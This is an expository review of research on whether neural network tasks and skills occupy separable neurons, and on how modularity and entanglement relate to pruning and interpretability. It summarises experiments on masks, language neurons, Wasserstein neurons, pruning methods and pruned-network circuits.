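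Once researchers have a mask that identifies the weights a network needs for task A, they can check whether the network can still perform task B with only those weights, by applying the mask, or without them, by inverting it.

They first trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer, with the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The masks shared many weights in the first and last layers and fewer in between, so the operations had separated to some extent. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so a standard overlap measure, the shared fraction of all weights in use, could reach only 26% even if every addition weight also served multiplication.

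Another experiment tested whether networks reuse parts. A network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to calculate a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The two sums shared few weights, although the network could have learned addition once and used it twice. Deleting the weights for the first sum from an ordinary feedforward network left it 20% accurate on that sum and 94% accurate on the other. In an LSTM, a network that processes its input over several steps, the figures were 2% and 100%.

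The networks had learned the same operation twice. Whether tasks shared parts of the network depended more on whether they had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they required the same calculation. Csordás and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks have difficulty sending data from different places to one shared part because the weights that move the data also transform it.

For compression, this separation is as wasteful as giving every task in the 120-neuron layer its own copy of the core.

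When the researchers trained a network on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently, it mostly used free weights for each task and began to share weights substantially between tasks only when the free ones ran out. The researchers could also force sharing in the later layers by starting each new mask with a strong preference for weights already in use.

They then looked for weights that serve a single class in image networks trained on CIFAR-10. They trained one mask on all ten classes and another with one class left out, leaving the final layer's mask unchanged. Accuracy on the missing class dropped sharply, but accuracy on the other classes fell only a little. Without the weights used only for airplanes, the network tended to label airplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds.

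This looks like much cleaner separation than Hod and colleagues found when they deleted clusters of neurons. One reason is that the mask search specifically targets weights the other classes can do without. The search also rewards suppressing the missing class, because with no airplanes in the data, predicting "airplane" is always a mistake. Some of the deleted weights may therefore have caused such mistakes rather than been devoted to airplanes. Even if the weights divided perfectly by class, there might be no whole neuron that an engineer could delete.

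### Grouping neurons into experts

If neurons with similar functions formed groups, researchers could study the groups instead of thousands of separate neurons. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) looked for such groups using MoEfication, which divides the neurons of an ordinary MLP into "experts", named after the blocks in mixture-of-experts models.

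MoEfication compares the neurons' incoming weights. Suppose four neurons have weights (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2), (−0.1, 0.9) and (0, 0.8). The first two respond mainly to the first input and the last two to the second, so each pair becomes an expert. In a real layer, the balanced k-means algorithm finds equal-sized groups of neurons with similar weights, which tend to be active together. Zhang and colleagues used the method only to label groups and did not change the model's computation.

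They worked with T5, a language model, and 576 small tests of three kinds: telling apart two senses of a word, recognising true facts, and standard language tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. For each test, they identified the 1% of neurons in each layer whose activations best predicted the answer. They then checked whether some experts contained more of these neurons than expected by chance.

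| Kind of test | Experts with an excess | Same, with neurons grouped at random | Concentration in those experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word senses | 33.8% | 25.2% | 2.0 times average |
| Facts | 21.4% | 6.1% | 2.7 times average |
| Language tasks | 12.0% | 0.7% | 3.3 times average |

Neurons that are good at language tasks cluster in certain experts. But at 3.3 times the average concentration, only about 3.3% of an expert's neurons are in the top 1% for a typical task. The other 97% may contribute in ways this measure misses, but the expert is far from being a group of specialized neurons.

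Zhang and colleagues also added random noise to the experts that best predicted four of the tasks. Disrupting 10% of the experts in the last four layers, about 3% of all experts in the model, reduced the model's accuracy to that of random guessing. This did more damage than disrupting the same number of individually chosen neurons, which suggests that the neurons in an expert work together.

The test provides little evidence about whether tasks are separable, because the researchers chose experts by their total score across four tasks, which favours experts that several tasks share. The damage also extended to five tasks not used in the selection. An engineer could not use these experts to remove one task and keep the others.

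Copies of the Switch Transformer, a model with built-in experts, scored 74.5 on average when finetuned using only the experts linked to a task and 72.8 when finetuned using only the other experts. The full model scored 73.2. Finetuning apparently let the other experts take over most of what the linked experts did.

Groups of neurons, or experts, formed early in T5's training. Their ranking by function was largely stable after about 15% of training, while the ranking of individual neurons took about 75% to stabilize. Pochinkov and colleagues found that the neurons they selected were also concentrated in MoEfication groups, more so than in untrained models. The match was closest in the early layers of the ViT and in the early and late layers of Mistral. In the middle layers, knowing which neurons fire together was less useful for finding the neurons for a particular category.

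### Skills in larger language models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested six models with 24 billion to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks. They divided the tasks into four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

To find the neurons for a task, they used pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A neuron's score is

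(activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × slope

where the slope measures how strongly the neuron's activation affects the model's preference for the right answer. A neuron needs both a change in activation and an effect on the output to score highly. This avoids the main weakness of scoring by activity alone.

For each task, they took the top 0.1% of neurons with positive scores. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. By Pochinkov and colleagues' measure, the share of each list that is also on the other, those overlaps are roughly 23% and 6%. Even within a domain, most of one task's top neurons were not on another task's list.

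The researchers then had the model do one task while they set the neurons found for a different task to the activations those neurons would have had on the alternative question. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were not. Language was the most separate domain. Interfering with its neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on tasks in other domains. For social reasoning, the difference between the same-domain and cross-domain effects was not statistically significant.

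These are among the clearest signs of separable skills in large models, but the method and the number of neurons affect the result. One of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, became steadily less selective as more neurons were altered:

| Share of neurons altered | Loss on tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
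| 1% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

Replacing a neuron's activation with one from a question with a different answer also pushes the model towards the wrong answer, which goes beyond removing the neuron. When Han, Andreas and colleagues set the top 0.1% of neurons to zero in the same model, as pruning would, the loss within formal reasoning was 6.2 points instead of 32.9. Losses in other domains stayed below one point. Deleting the most specialised neurons therefore weakens a skill without removing it, and deleting enough to remove it would probably harm other skills.

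*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) shows that the choice of unit matters too. Li and Subramani studied six tasks, including addition and science exam questions, in five models with two to four billion weights. They identified the most important 10% of units for each example, then defined a task's circuit as the units in that top 10% for at least half of its examples. They did this once with individual MLP neurons as the units, and once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks.

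When circuits were built from attention heads and MLP blocks, zeroing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy only slightly more than zeroing another task's circuit. The difference was 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how importance was scored. These circuits were largely made of the same MLP blocks. When circuits were built from neurons, the difference was 29.4 or 26.8 points, and circuits for unrelated tasks barely overlapped.

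The neuron circuits typically contained only about 4% of the neurons that mattered on a given example, while circuits of heads and blocks contained 78% to 89% of the components that mattered. Two addition problems might each depend on thousands of neurons but share few of them. The sets of neurons that the two scoring methods identified for a task also overlapped by only 16%. Removing a list of "addition neurons" can therefore damage addition even if the list omits most of the neurons the model uses for any particular sum.

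Overlap varies between models as well. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) selected the most influential 0.5% of neurons for each of seven tasks. In two Gemma models, at least 5% of the selected neurons were shared across tasks. In GPT-OSS-20B, the neurons for a test of everyday physical knowledge barely overlapped with those for the other tasks. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) found that most of the critical neurons in two vision-language models mattered to only one of four tasks, which included captioning pictures and reading text in them.

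### Languages and refusals

Languages seem like good candidates for separation, since they have different words and often different scripts. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, tested this in LLaMA2-7B. They compared neurons selected by how often they were active in a language with neurons selected by relevance, a measure of how much they contribute to the model's output. They set each selection to zero and gave the model multiple-choice tests in three languages. These are some of the scores:

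| Neurons removed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Vietnamese, chosen by activity | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| Vietnamese, chosen by relevance | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Chinese, chosen by relevance | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Random, same number as for Chinese | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

The neurons most active in Vietnamese were hardly needed for it. Removing the neurons chosen by relevance reduced the Vietnamese score to the level of guessing, but it also lowered the English score by more than ten points. Le and Li describe such neurons as selective but not exclusive.

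The method failed for Chinese. Removing the neurons it selected for Chinese harmed Vietnamese more than Chinese, and removing random neurons harmed Chinese more than removing the selected ones. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible explanation from a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. It compares the full range of each neuron's activations in seven languages and allows a neuron to belong to several languages. About 93% of the neurons linked to Chinese were also linked to another language, most often Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese.

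In that model, removing the neurons linked only to Chinese had almost no effect. Replacing the activations of 232 neurons linked to both Chinese and Japanese with their averages from other languages raised the model's loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese, which multiplies perplexity by about 3.5 and 2.5. These neurons form a sensible group to study, but an engineer could not use them to remove Japanese and keep Chinese.

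A neuron's position may also affect how specific it is. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) divides language neurons into two types, one that acts earlier in the model and one that acts closer to the output. Switching off one language's earlier neurons changed the model's internal representation of a second language about as much as switching off the second language's own earlier neurons. The later neurons were much more specific to their own language.

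Refusal provides another test because most other tasks don't need it. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), researchers removed neurons that vision-language models used to refuse harmful requests. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models with complete results. In one model, the search found 76 neurons, then 22 more after those were removed, and then another seven, so a single round of removal can miss backups.

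The function of these neurons is less certain. In some of the models, removing them mainly eliminated standard refusal phrases. Similarly, *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports that deleting the top 50 safety neurons in Qwen3-4B changed the wording of refusals without producing harmful answers. Refusal phrases such as "I cannot help with that" are easier to separate from the rest of a model than its ability to recognise a harmful request.

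### What partial overlap allows

Low overlap between lists of selected neurons can make tasks look more separate than they are. Selective pruning selects neurons that are unusually active on one task, so it tends to miss neurons that every task uses. In the 120-neuron layer with a shared core, it would ideally select only each task's private neurons, so the four lists would not overlap even though every task also depends on the 20 core neurons. Such lists are therefore more useful for removing, or at least weakening, a task than for narrowing a broad model to one skill.

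For interpretability, partial overlap is a problem only if the shared neurons do unrelated things for different tasks. Medical abstracts and medical exam questions should share neurons if both require the same knowledge. Removing a shared neuron would harm both tasks whether or not it does the same thing for each, so deletion experiments alone can't distinguish useful reuse from accidental mixing.

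It is also unclear how finely to divide a model's neurons. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts them into as many groups as the researcher requests. One of ten groups covers programming, but requesting 20 splits it into more specialised groups, including one for analysing and debugging code. Neither division is obviously correct, and neurons may not be the best units to divide. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) found that tasks with overlapping neurons often still occupied separate directions in activation space.

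## Whether tangled neurons and skills are harder to prune

If disentangled networks are easier to compress, tangled ones should be harder to prune. Researchers have tested this on individual neurons in language models and on whole skills in smaller networks. Pruning some neurons harms a model much more than pruning others, but those neurons may not be the polysemantic ones. When skills are tangled, it is hard to remove one and keep another, but engineers can still make the network smaller.

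### Neurons with irregular outputs

Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, studied the weighted sums that a language model's neurons compute before the activation function. Over many inputs, most neurons' sums roughly follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), but a few neurons in every MLP have very different, irregular distributions. Sawmya and colleagues consider these neurons highly entangled, and measure how irregular each distribution is by its Wasserstein distance from a Gaussian.

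They first shift and rescale each neuron's outputs to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that only the shape of the distribution matters. The distance is then

W₁ = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(z) − Φ⁻¹(z)| dz

where F⁻¹(z) is the value that a share z of the neuron's outputs fall below, and Φ⁻¹(z) is the same for the bell curve. This amounts to sorting the outputs, sorting an equal number of draws from the bell curve, pairing them in order and averaging the gaps.

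Suppose a neuron outputs 3 for half of all inputs and 7 for the other half. Rescaling turns these into −1 and 1. The lower half of the draws from a standard bell curve pair with −1 and the upper half with 1. The neuron's score is the average gap within these pairs, about 0.54. A neuron whose outputs follow a bell curve scores 0. In Llama-2-7B, a randomly chosen neuron scored 0.050, and one of the irregular neurons, which the paper calls Wasserstein neurons, scored 0.524.

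The paper calls these neurons entangled because they give very different outputs for similar inputs. For each pair of inputs, Sawmya and colleagues divide the difference in the neuron's output by the distance between the inputs, after scaling the output differences by their median and the input distances by their maximum. If two inputs are a tenth as far apart as the most distant pair, but their outputs differ by twice the median, the ratio is 20. The average ratio, which they call mapping difficulty, correlates strongly with the Wasserstein distance.

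To test how well these neurons withstand pruning, the researchers pruned only 3% of the neurons in every MLP layer of Llama-3-8B. They used SparseGPT, which chooses weights with the help of sample inputs and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. Pruning the neurons with the highest Wasserstein distances did far more damage than pruning random ones, and more than pruning those with the largest average outputs, the most variable outputs or the largest weights. The model's performance collapsed once the high-distance neurons had lost at least 95% of their weights, but it kept most of its abilities when random neurons lost as many.

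Heavily pruning these neurons clearly damages the model, but the experiment doesn't show that entanglement is the reason. It varied which neurons lost weights, not how entangled they were, and Wasserstein neurons may simply have a more important function in the model.

Nor does it follow that an engineer should leave them alone. Sawmya and colleagues tried this in Llama-2-7B, pruning the other neurons harder to keep the total number of weights the same. The table gives the perplexity:

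| Overall sparsity | All neurons pruned equally | Top 3% left unpruned | Top 10% left unpruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.22 | 6.26 | 6.52 |
| 70% | 12.73 | 14.70 | 19.48 |
| 80% | 33.26 | 40.40 | 79.53 |

At 80% overall, sparing 3% of the neurons raises the sparsity of the rest to 82.5%, and the additional damage there outweighs the benefit.

### A sparse copy for each cluster of inputs

Sawmya and colleagues also developed a method called Sparse Expansion, which gives different inputs different sparse versions of the same layer:

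1. Run sample text through the model and collect the inputs to the layer.
2. Group similar inputs into 16 clusters.
3. Make 16 copies of the layer's weights and prune each with SparseGPT, using only the inputs in its cluster.
4. When the model runs, send each input to the copy for its cluster.

If the clusters happened to separate the inputs for which a neuron outputs 3 from those for which it outputs 7, each copy would only need to produce one value. Something similar happened in a layer of Pythia-1.4B, where 98% of the Wasserstein neurons had a lower Wasserstein distance within clusters than over all inputs. The median decrease was 42%.

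Entangled neurons also gained more from Sparse Expansion. When the researchers pruned 90% of the weights in Llama-2-7B, SparseGPT's error was 77% larger than Sparse Expansion's on the neuron with a score of 0.524, and 18% larger on the random neuron.

At 50% sparsity, Sparse Expansion lowered Llama-2-7B's perplexity from SparseGPT's 5.71 to 5.58, compared with 5.12 for the dense model. Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model, also did better on tests of science knowledge (ARC-Easy), word prediction (Lambada) and general knowledge (MMLU):

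| Method | ARC-Easy | Lambada | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 65.5% | 54.0% | 37.7% |
| Wanda | 50.8% | 31.5% | 25.4% |
| SparseGPT | 55.6% | 31.6% | 25.0% |
| Sparse Expansion | 57.7% | 35.8% | 28.7% |

The comparison is uneven, because Sparse Expansion stores 16 times as many nonzero weights as SparseGPT. At 50% sparsity, the 16 copies contain eight times as many nonzero weights as the original layer, and at 90% they contain 1.6 times as many. The method can save computation, since each input uses only one copy, but it doesn't save memory. Sawmya and colleagues acknowledge that it is probably impractical without further work.

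The improvement is also weak evidence that entanglement makes pruning hard. Nearly every neuron benefited, and each copy's task is easier simply because it handles a narrower range of inputs. The researchers also estimated how many bell curves it would take to describe each neuron's outputs, which might reflect how many different things the neuron does, but this number explained at most 0.1% of the variation in how much neurons benefited. Wasserstein distance predicted the benefit better than any other measure they tried, but this is still a correlation.

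### Whether irregular neurons are polysemantic

A neuron can have a high Wasserstein distance without being polysemantic. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 for the 5% of pictures that contain a wheel and 0 for all others. It responds to a single concept, but its distance is about 0.82, well above that of the entangled neuron in Llama-2-7B. A neuron that adds up a hundred unrelated features of similar strength would have outputs close to a bell curve and a distance near zero.

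Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, describe this kind of entanglement as "orthogonal" to superposition. For individual Wasserstein neurons in Pythia-1.4B, they found the pairs of similar inputs that each neuron separated most. One neuron separated "and" from other words, another separated punctuation from everything else, and a third isolated numbers. These look more like single grammatical functions than mixtures of unrelated ones. However, these neurons are selected examples, and the pairs a neuron separates most may not show everything it does.

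The same researchers also tested what the models use these neurons for. Modern activation functions let some negative signals through, so the researchers set only the negative sums to zero in the 1% of neurons with the highest Wasserstein distances. As a control, they did the same to enough low-scoring neurons to raise perplexity by a similar amount, which took 40% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, 50% in Mistral 7B and 20% in Qwen3 8B. They then ran TSE, a grammar test that checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a nearly identical incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%.

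| Model | Unaltered | Top 1% altered | Low-scoring neurons altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 55.2% | 85.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 84.6% | 54.6% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8% | 78.6% | 82.4% |

On eight tests of other abilities, Llama's scores fell by an average of about 4 percentage points when the researchers altered the top 1% of neurons and 11 points when they altered the low-scoring ones. Mistral showed a similar contrast, but Qwen did not.

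This is causal evidence that at least two of the models rely on Wasserstein neurons for grammar. It also suggests that pruning them may do so much damage simply because nearly every sentence depends on grammar. In the 120-neuron layer, they would belong to the core that all tasks share. They might even be more specialised than most neurons, the opposite of what we would expect if tangled neurons were the hard ones to prune. But the experiment removed negative signals rather than weights, so it doesn't show why the neurons are sensitive to pruning.

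### Pruning rules that preserve differences

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *The Sparsity Whisperer*, turned the work on Wasserstein neurons into practical pruning rules. The simplest, Wisp, changes Wanda's score to

S_ij = |W_ij| × ‖ΔX_j‖₂

where ΔX_j lists the differences in input j between random pairs of samples. If one input is always 10 and another alternates between 0 and 2, Wanda gives more weight to the constant input because it is larger. Wisp gives it a score of zero, because a constant input cannot help a neuron tell samples apart. A more elaborate version, Wisp+, calculates the differences separately for each neuron, using the pairs that the neuron separates most for their distance.

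Pruning 65% of Llama 2 7B's weights resulted in a perplexity of 18.81 with Wanda, 14.61 with Wisp and 13.17 with Wisp+. At 50% sparsity, the three methods were nearly equal, at 6.31, 6.25 and 6.25. A similar change to SparseGPT lowered the perplexity at 65% sparsity from 10.64 to 9.46.

Most of the gain did not depend on protecting Wasserstein neurons. After pruning with Wisp, these neurons separated similar inputs about as well as they did after pruning with Wanda, and only Wisp+ did clearly better. Yet Wisp achieved about three quarters of Wisp+'s improvement in perplexity at 65% sparsity. Kong and colleagues note that Wisp's score essentially measures how much each input varies around its average, so it may be a better way to score weights in any neuron.

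### Removing one skill from a small network

Skills can be tangled even if individual neurons are easy to interpret, so Michaud and colleagues tested pruning on networks whose skills they had designed. The skills are parity tasks, in which a network must report whether the number of 1s in a set of bits is odd or even. Each input has six control bits, one for each of the subtasks A to F, and 18 task bits, three for each subtask. If only A's control bit is on, the answer is the parity of A's three task bits. If only the control bits for A, B and C are on, the answer is the parity of their nine task bits together. For example, if those bits are 101, 111 and 010, there are six 1s and the answer is even.

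The networks learned tasks A, B, C and their combination ABC, and also D, E, F and DEF. The two families use different task bits, so a network could in principle give each its own neurons. Michaud and colleagues tried to keep ABC and remove DEF by deleting the neurons that mattered least to ABC, then training the remaining network on ABC for 1,000 steps. That is too few steps to learn ABC from scratch, so if accuracy recovered, some of the original circuitry must have survived.

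The network was pruned as far as possible while it could still recover to 98% accuracy on the ABC family of subtasks. Even then, a little training could often restore some of its performance on the DEF family. Some neurons mattered to subtasks in both families, even though the families shared no task bits.

How entangled the families were depended heavily on the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Pruning for ABC permanently removed DEF in some networks but not in others of the same size. Entanglement therefore depends on more than the tasks, and an experiment on a single trained network may provide little evidence about whether two skills can be separated in general.

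Entanglement clearly made DEF harder to remove, but it did not necessarily make the networks harder to shrink. Michaud and colleagues do not report whether the more entangled networks needed more neurons to keep ABC.

### Training skills into fewer neurons

To make the skills easier to separate, they trained the networks further on ABC with a penalty called group lasso. It adds up the length of each neuron's list of weights:

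R = Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θᵢ²)

where g is a neuron and θᵢ is one of its weights. If one neuron has weights of 3 and 4, the penalty is 5. If two neurons have one of these weights each, it is 3 + 4 = 7. The penalty therefore favours concentrating weights in a few neurons, so that others fall to zero and an engineer can delete them.

After 10,000 steps of this training, the researchers could prune the network further without losing ABC, and they could not restore DEF at any level of sparsity. The intervention changed several things at once, though. The penalty shrinks neurons directly, and training only on ABC does nothing to preserve DEF. The network may have become easier to prune for those reasons rather than because its skills had separated.

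The penalty was less useful in a language model. Michaud and colleagues used it while training Llama-3.2-1B on Python code, and the model lost less performance when they later deleted neurons. But it was more efficient to prune the original model without the penalty, then train it on Python to recover the lost performance.

### Pruning, distillation and training from scratch

An engineer who wants a narrow model could also train a small one from scratch or by distillation, neither of which requires finding the right neurons. Michaud and colleagues compared the options on MNIST, with the even digits as the narrow task. They started with a network of two 1,200-neuron layers and looked for the smallest network that could reach 97% accuracy with a given amount of training data. Pruning beat both alternatives, and only pruning reliably reached 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

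For a given model size and amount of Python text, a pruned Llama-3.2-1B also predicted Python code better than a new model trained from scratch or by distillation from Llama-3.1-8B. This comparison doesn't count the compute used to train the original Llama-3.2-1B.

Some narrow skills may be almost impossible to learn from narrow data. In a harder version of the parity tasks, the combination of four subtasks required computing the parity of 16 bits. None of 40 networks trained only on the combined task learned it, even after two billion examples. When the training data also included the four simpler subtasks, 27 of 40 networks learned it. An engineer who wants only one skill may therefore need to train a broad network first.

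Pruning worked well in Llama even though the researchers found no distinct set of Python neurons. In one comparison, they removed half of the MLP neurons and 20% of the dimensions in the stream that connects the layers. When they removed the ones least important for Python, the model needed 5,365 training steps to return to its original loss of about 1.3. When they removed them at random, the loss was 1.301 after the same number of steps. Selecting by importance helped at first, but the advantage disappeared with further training.

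Michaud and colleagues take this as a sign that Python skills are spread across the model. But training may have rebuilt what pruning destroyed. Their estimates of importance also correlated fairly well with the measured effects of ablation for neurons (0.80 on a logarithmic scale), but almost not at all for dimensions of the stream (0.05). They tested the pruned models only on Python, so it is unclear how much of their other abilities the models had lost.

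### Changing how disentangled a network is

A more direct test would make some networks more disentangled than others, then prune them all equally. *Impact of Disentanglement on Pruning Neural Networks* (Shneider, Rostami and colleagues, 2023) made an early attempt with a beta-VAE, a network that learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from them. A setting called β sets the strength of a penalty that encourages the numbers to vary independently, which is meant to disentangle the factors behind the images.

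The researchers added a classifier that reads the list of numbers. After training, they removed the part that rebuilds images, deleted the smallest 50% of the weights and trained for two more passes through the data. These are the average accuracies, from up to three runs:

| Network | MNIST, unpruned | MNIST, pruned | CIFAR-10, unpruned | CIFAR-10, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 98.2% | 97.3% | 78.1% | 78.1% |
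| β = 1 | 96.3% | 90.0% | 49.0% | 48.8% |
| β = 3 | 95.3% | 92.5% | 51.1% | 49.3% |
| β = 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 47.2% | 51.3% |
| β = 10 | 95.7% | 95.9% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

On MNIST, pruning reduced accuracy less at higher β, as expected if disentanglement makes networks easier to prune. But the pruned accuracy at β = 1 had a standard deviation of 7.3 points, so the trend could be chance. On CIFAR-10 there was no clear trend, and at β = 10 the network was no more accurate than random guessing among the ten classes. The ordinary classifier was more accurate on both datasets and lost little or no accuracy from pruning.

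Shneider and colleagues call their results inconclusive. They controlled β but did not measure disentanglement, so they could not tell whether a higher β had produced it. Even a clear result would have been about the factors behind images, not about whether separate tasks used separate neurons.

The experiments in which Kong and colleagues divided the same number of nonzero weights among more neurons come closer to a causal test. On the tasks with groups of on-or-off inputs, they measured each feature's capacity, its share of a dimension:

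Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

A feature with a neuron to itself has a capacity of 1. The snout, wheel and brick features, which share two neurons, each have a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds. Dividing the weights among more neurons raised the total capacity, and networks that gained more capacity tended to gain more accuracy. Among networks with the same number of neurons and nonzero weights, those whose new neurons had overlapping inputs generally did worse.

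Kong and colleagues also tried this on small CIFAR-100 classifiers that worked from image features extracted by another model. A 32-neuron classifier with its weights divided among 128 neurons was as accurate as a dense one with 1.2 times as many nonzero weights, so reducing interference saved about a sixth of the weights. However, they got this saving by adding neurons and training further, so it doesn't show that a disentangled network would lose less accuracy from pruning after training.

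## Whether pruning a trained network makes it easier to interpret

A pruned network has fewer connections to explain, so it might be easier to understand even if its tasks remain entangled. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Jonathan Frankle and David Bau set out three possibilities. Pruning might make no difference until it also reduces accuracy. It might improve interpretability, if the surplus weights only obscure a simpler function. Or it might reduce interpretability, if having fewer weights forces the network to combine concepts until people can no longer recognise them. Their results showed no difference. A much more detailed study from 2026 found that pruning makes the weights more modular but leaves the circuits as large as before.

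### Counting units that match concepts

Frankle and Bau trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and used network dissection, with an overlap threshold of 5%, to count the units that matched a labelled concept. They examined the 2,048 units in the last group of layers, where they expected to find detectors for objects and scenes.

Each round of pruning removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained the network again. The paper describes removing the weights with the highest magnitudes, but this is evidently a mistake, since the method it cites removes those with the lowest. The pruning deleted no whole units, so a pruned network could in principle have as many interpretable units as before.

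Pruning did not increase the number of interpretable units at any stage. In all three runs, that number and the network's accuracy held steady over the first eight rounds of pruning, which left 16.8% of the weights. After that, both declined, and the network was more likely to lose detectors for objects and scenes than for simpler concepts. (According to the abstract, the decline starts later, when more than 90% of the weights have been removed.)

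After ten rounds of pruning had removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the units that had been interpretable still were, and about 70% of those matched the same concept as before. So only a little over half of the originally interpretable units kept their concept. Some of this change may be due to retraining rather than pruning, but the paper does not report how many units change concept when a dense network is reset and retrained in the same way.

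Frankle and Bau acknowledge that deleting whole filters might give a different result. Deleting filters could raise the share of interpretable units without changing the units that remain. If 800 of 2,000 units match a concept and an engineer deletes 400 that don't, the share rises from 40% to 50%.

In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) removed both individual weights and larger structures from the classifier GoogLeNet. They found no significant relationship between the amount of pruning and the Mechanistic Interpretability Score, an automated measure of how understandable a network's units are. But networks with extremely low accuracy could score highly, so the measure may not capture whether people can understand why a network makes correct decisions.

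### A control for finetuning

Finetuning changes a network even without pruning, so comparing the original network with a pruned and finetuned one mixes the effects of pruning and finetuning. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) separates them by also finetuning an unpruned copy in the same way.

Zhang pruned DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, mainly with the Wanda method. To recover performance, Zhang then retrained the pruned models for two passes through the training images, either by finetuning on the labels or by distillation from the original model.

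Zhang measured how modular the weights were by comparing each block's normalised cut with that of shuffled copies. The difference, called the modularity gap, is larger for more modular weights. A stricter version shuffles only the remaining weights among their own positions, which keeps the pattern of deleted weights intact.

| Model | Accuracy | Modularity gap | Gap with pruning pattern kept |
|---|---|---|---|
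| Original | 83.7% | 0.27 | – |
| Finetuned without pruning | 81.6% | 0.27 | – |
| 70% pruned, then finetuned | 80.4% | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 90% pruned, then finetuned | 61.5% | 1.03 | 0.48 |

Pruning to 70% sparsity doubled the gap between the network and its shuffled copies, and pruning to 90% nearly quadrupled it. Finetuning alone left the gap unchanged. The gap was much smaller when the shuffled copies kept the same pattern of surviving weights, so most of the added structure came from which weights survived rather than from their sizes.

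### Class circuits before and after pruning

More modular weights would be more useful to a researcher if the model also made decisions in a simpler way. To test whether it does, Zhang extracted class circuits, sets of nodes that can each reproduce the model's decision on whether a picture belongs to one class, such as American alligators. The model has 74,160 nodes, including MLP neurons, parts of attention heads and single dimensions of the activations that pass between them. Zhang replaced the activation of every node outside the circuit with its average (mean ablation).

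Zhang found the circuits by training a mask over the nodes, much as Csordás and colleagues trained masks over weights. The masked model had to reproduce the original model's decisions, because a circuit trained on the correct labels could learn to fix the model's mistakes. Zhang also stopped the normalisation layers from amplifying the remaining nodes, because amplification can make a few nodes appear sufficient for a task that needs many.

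It is only fair to compare the sizes of two circuits if they match their models equally well, since a circuit can always shrink by matching less closely. Zhang measured the match with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the share of pictures on which the circuit and the model agree, and c is the agreement expected by chance. If each assigns half of the pictures to the class, c is 50%, and 85% agreement gives a κ of 0.70. Heavily pruned models often fail to recognise the class at all. If each assigns only a fifth of the pictures to the class, c is 68%, and the same 85% agreement gives a κ of 0.53.

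For each class, Zhang took the lowest κ that any model's circuit reached and trimmed the other circuits to that level. The original model's alligator circuit, for example, shrank from 16.7% of the nodes to 15.8%. The table shows averages over 100 classes. The shared core consists of the nodes that appear in at least 90% of a model's class circuits.

| Model | Circuit size | Classes with a smaller circuit than in the original | Shared core |
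|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.0% of nodes | – | 2.66% of nodes |
| 70% pruned, distilled | 15.6% | 30 of 100 | 2.82% |
| 70% pruned, finetuned | 15.8% | 31 of 100 | 2.90% |
| 90% pruned, distilled | 15.9% | 35 of 100 | 3.11% |
| 90% pruned, finetuned | 15.8% | 32 of 100 | 3.11% |

The pruned models' circuits were slightly larger, with about 420 to 620 more nodes than the unpruned models' roughly 11,100. They were also no more separate, since the core they shared, relative to circuit size, hardly changed at 70% sparsity and was about 11% larger at 90%.

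Finetuning explains only part of the growth in circuit size. When Zhang compared only the original, the finetuned control and the 70% pruned model, finetuning added 0.24 percentage points to the average circuit and pruning added another 0.58. Magnitude pruning enlarged the circuits by 2.12 points in total.

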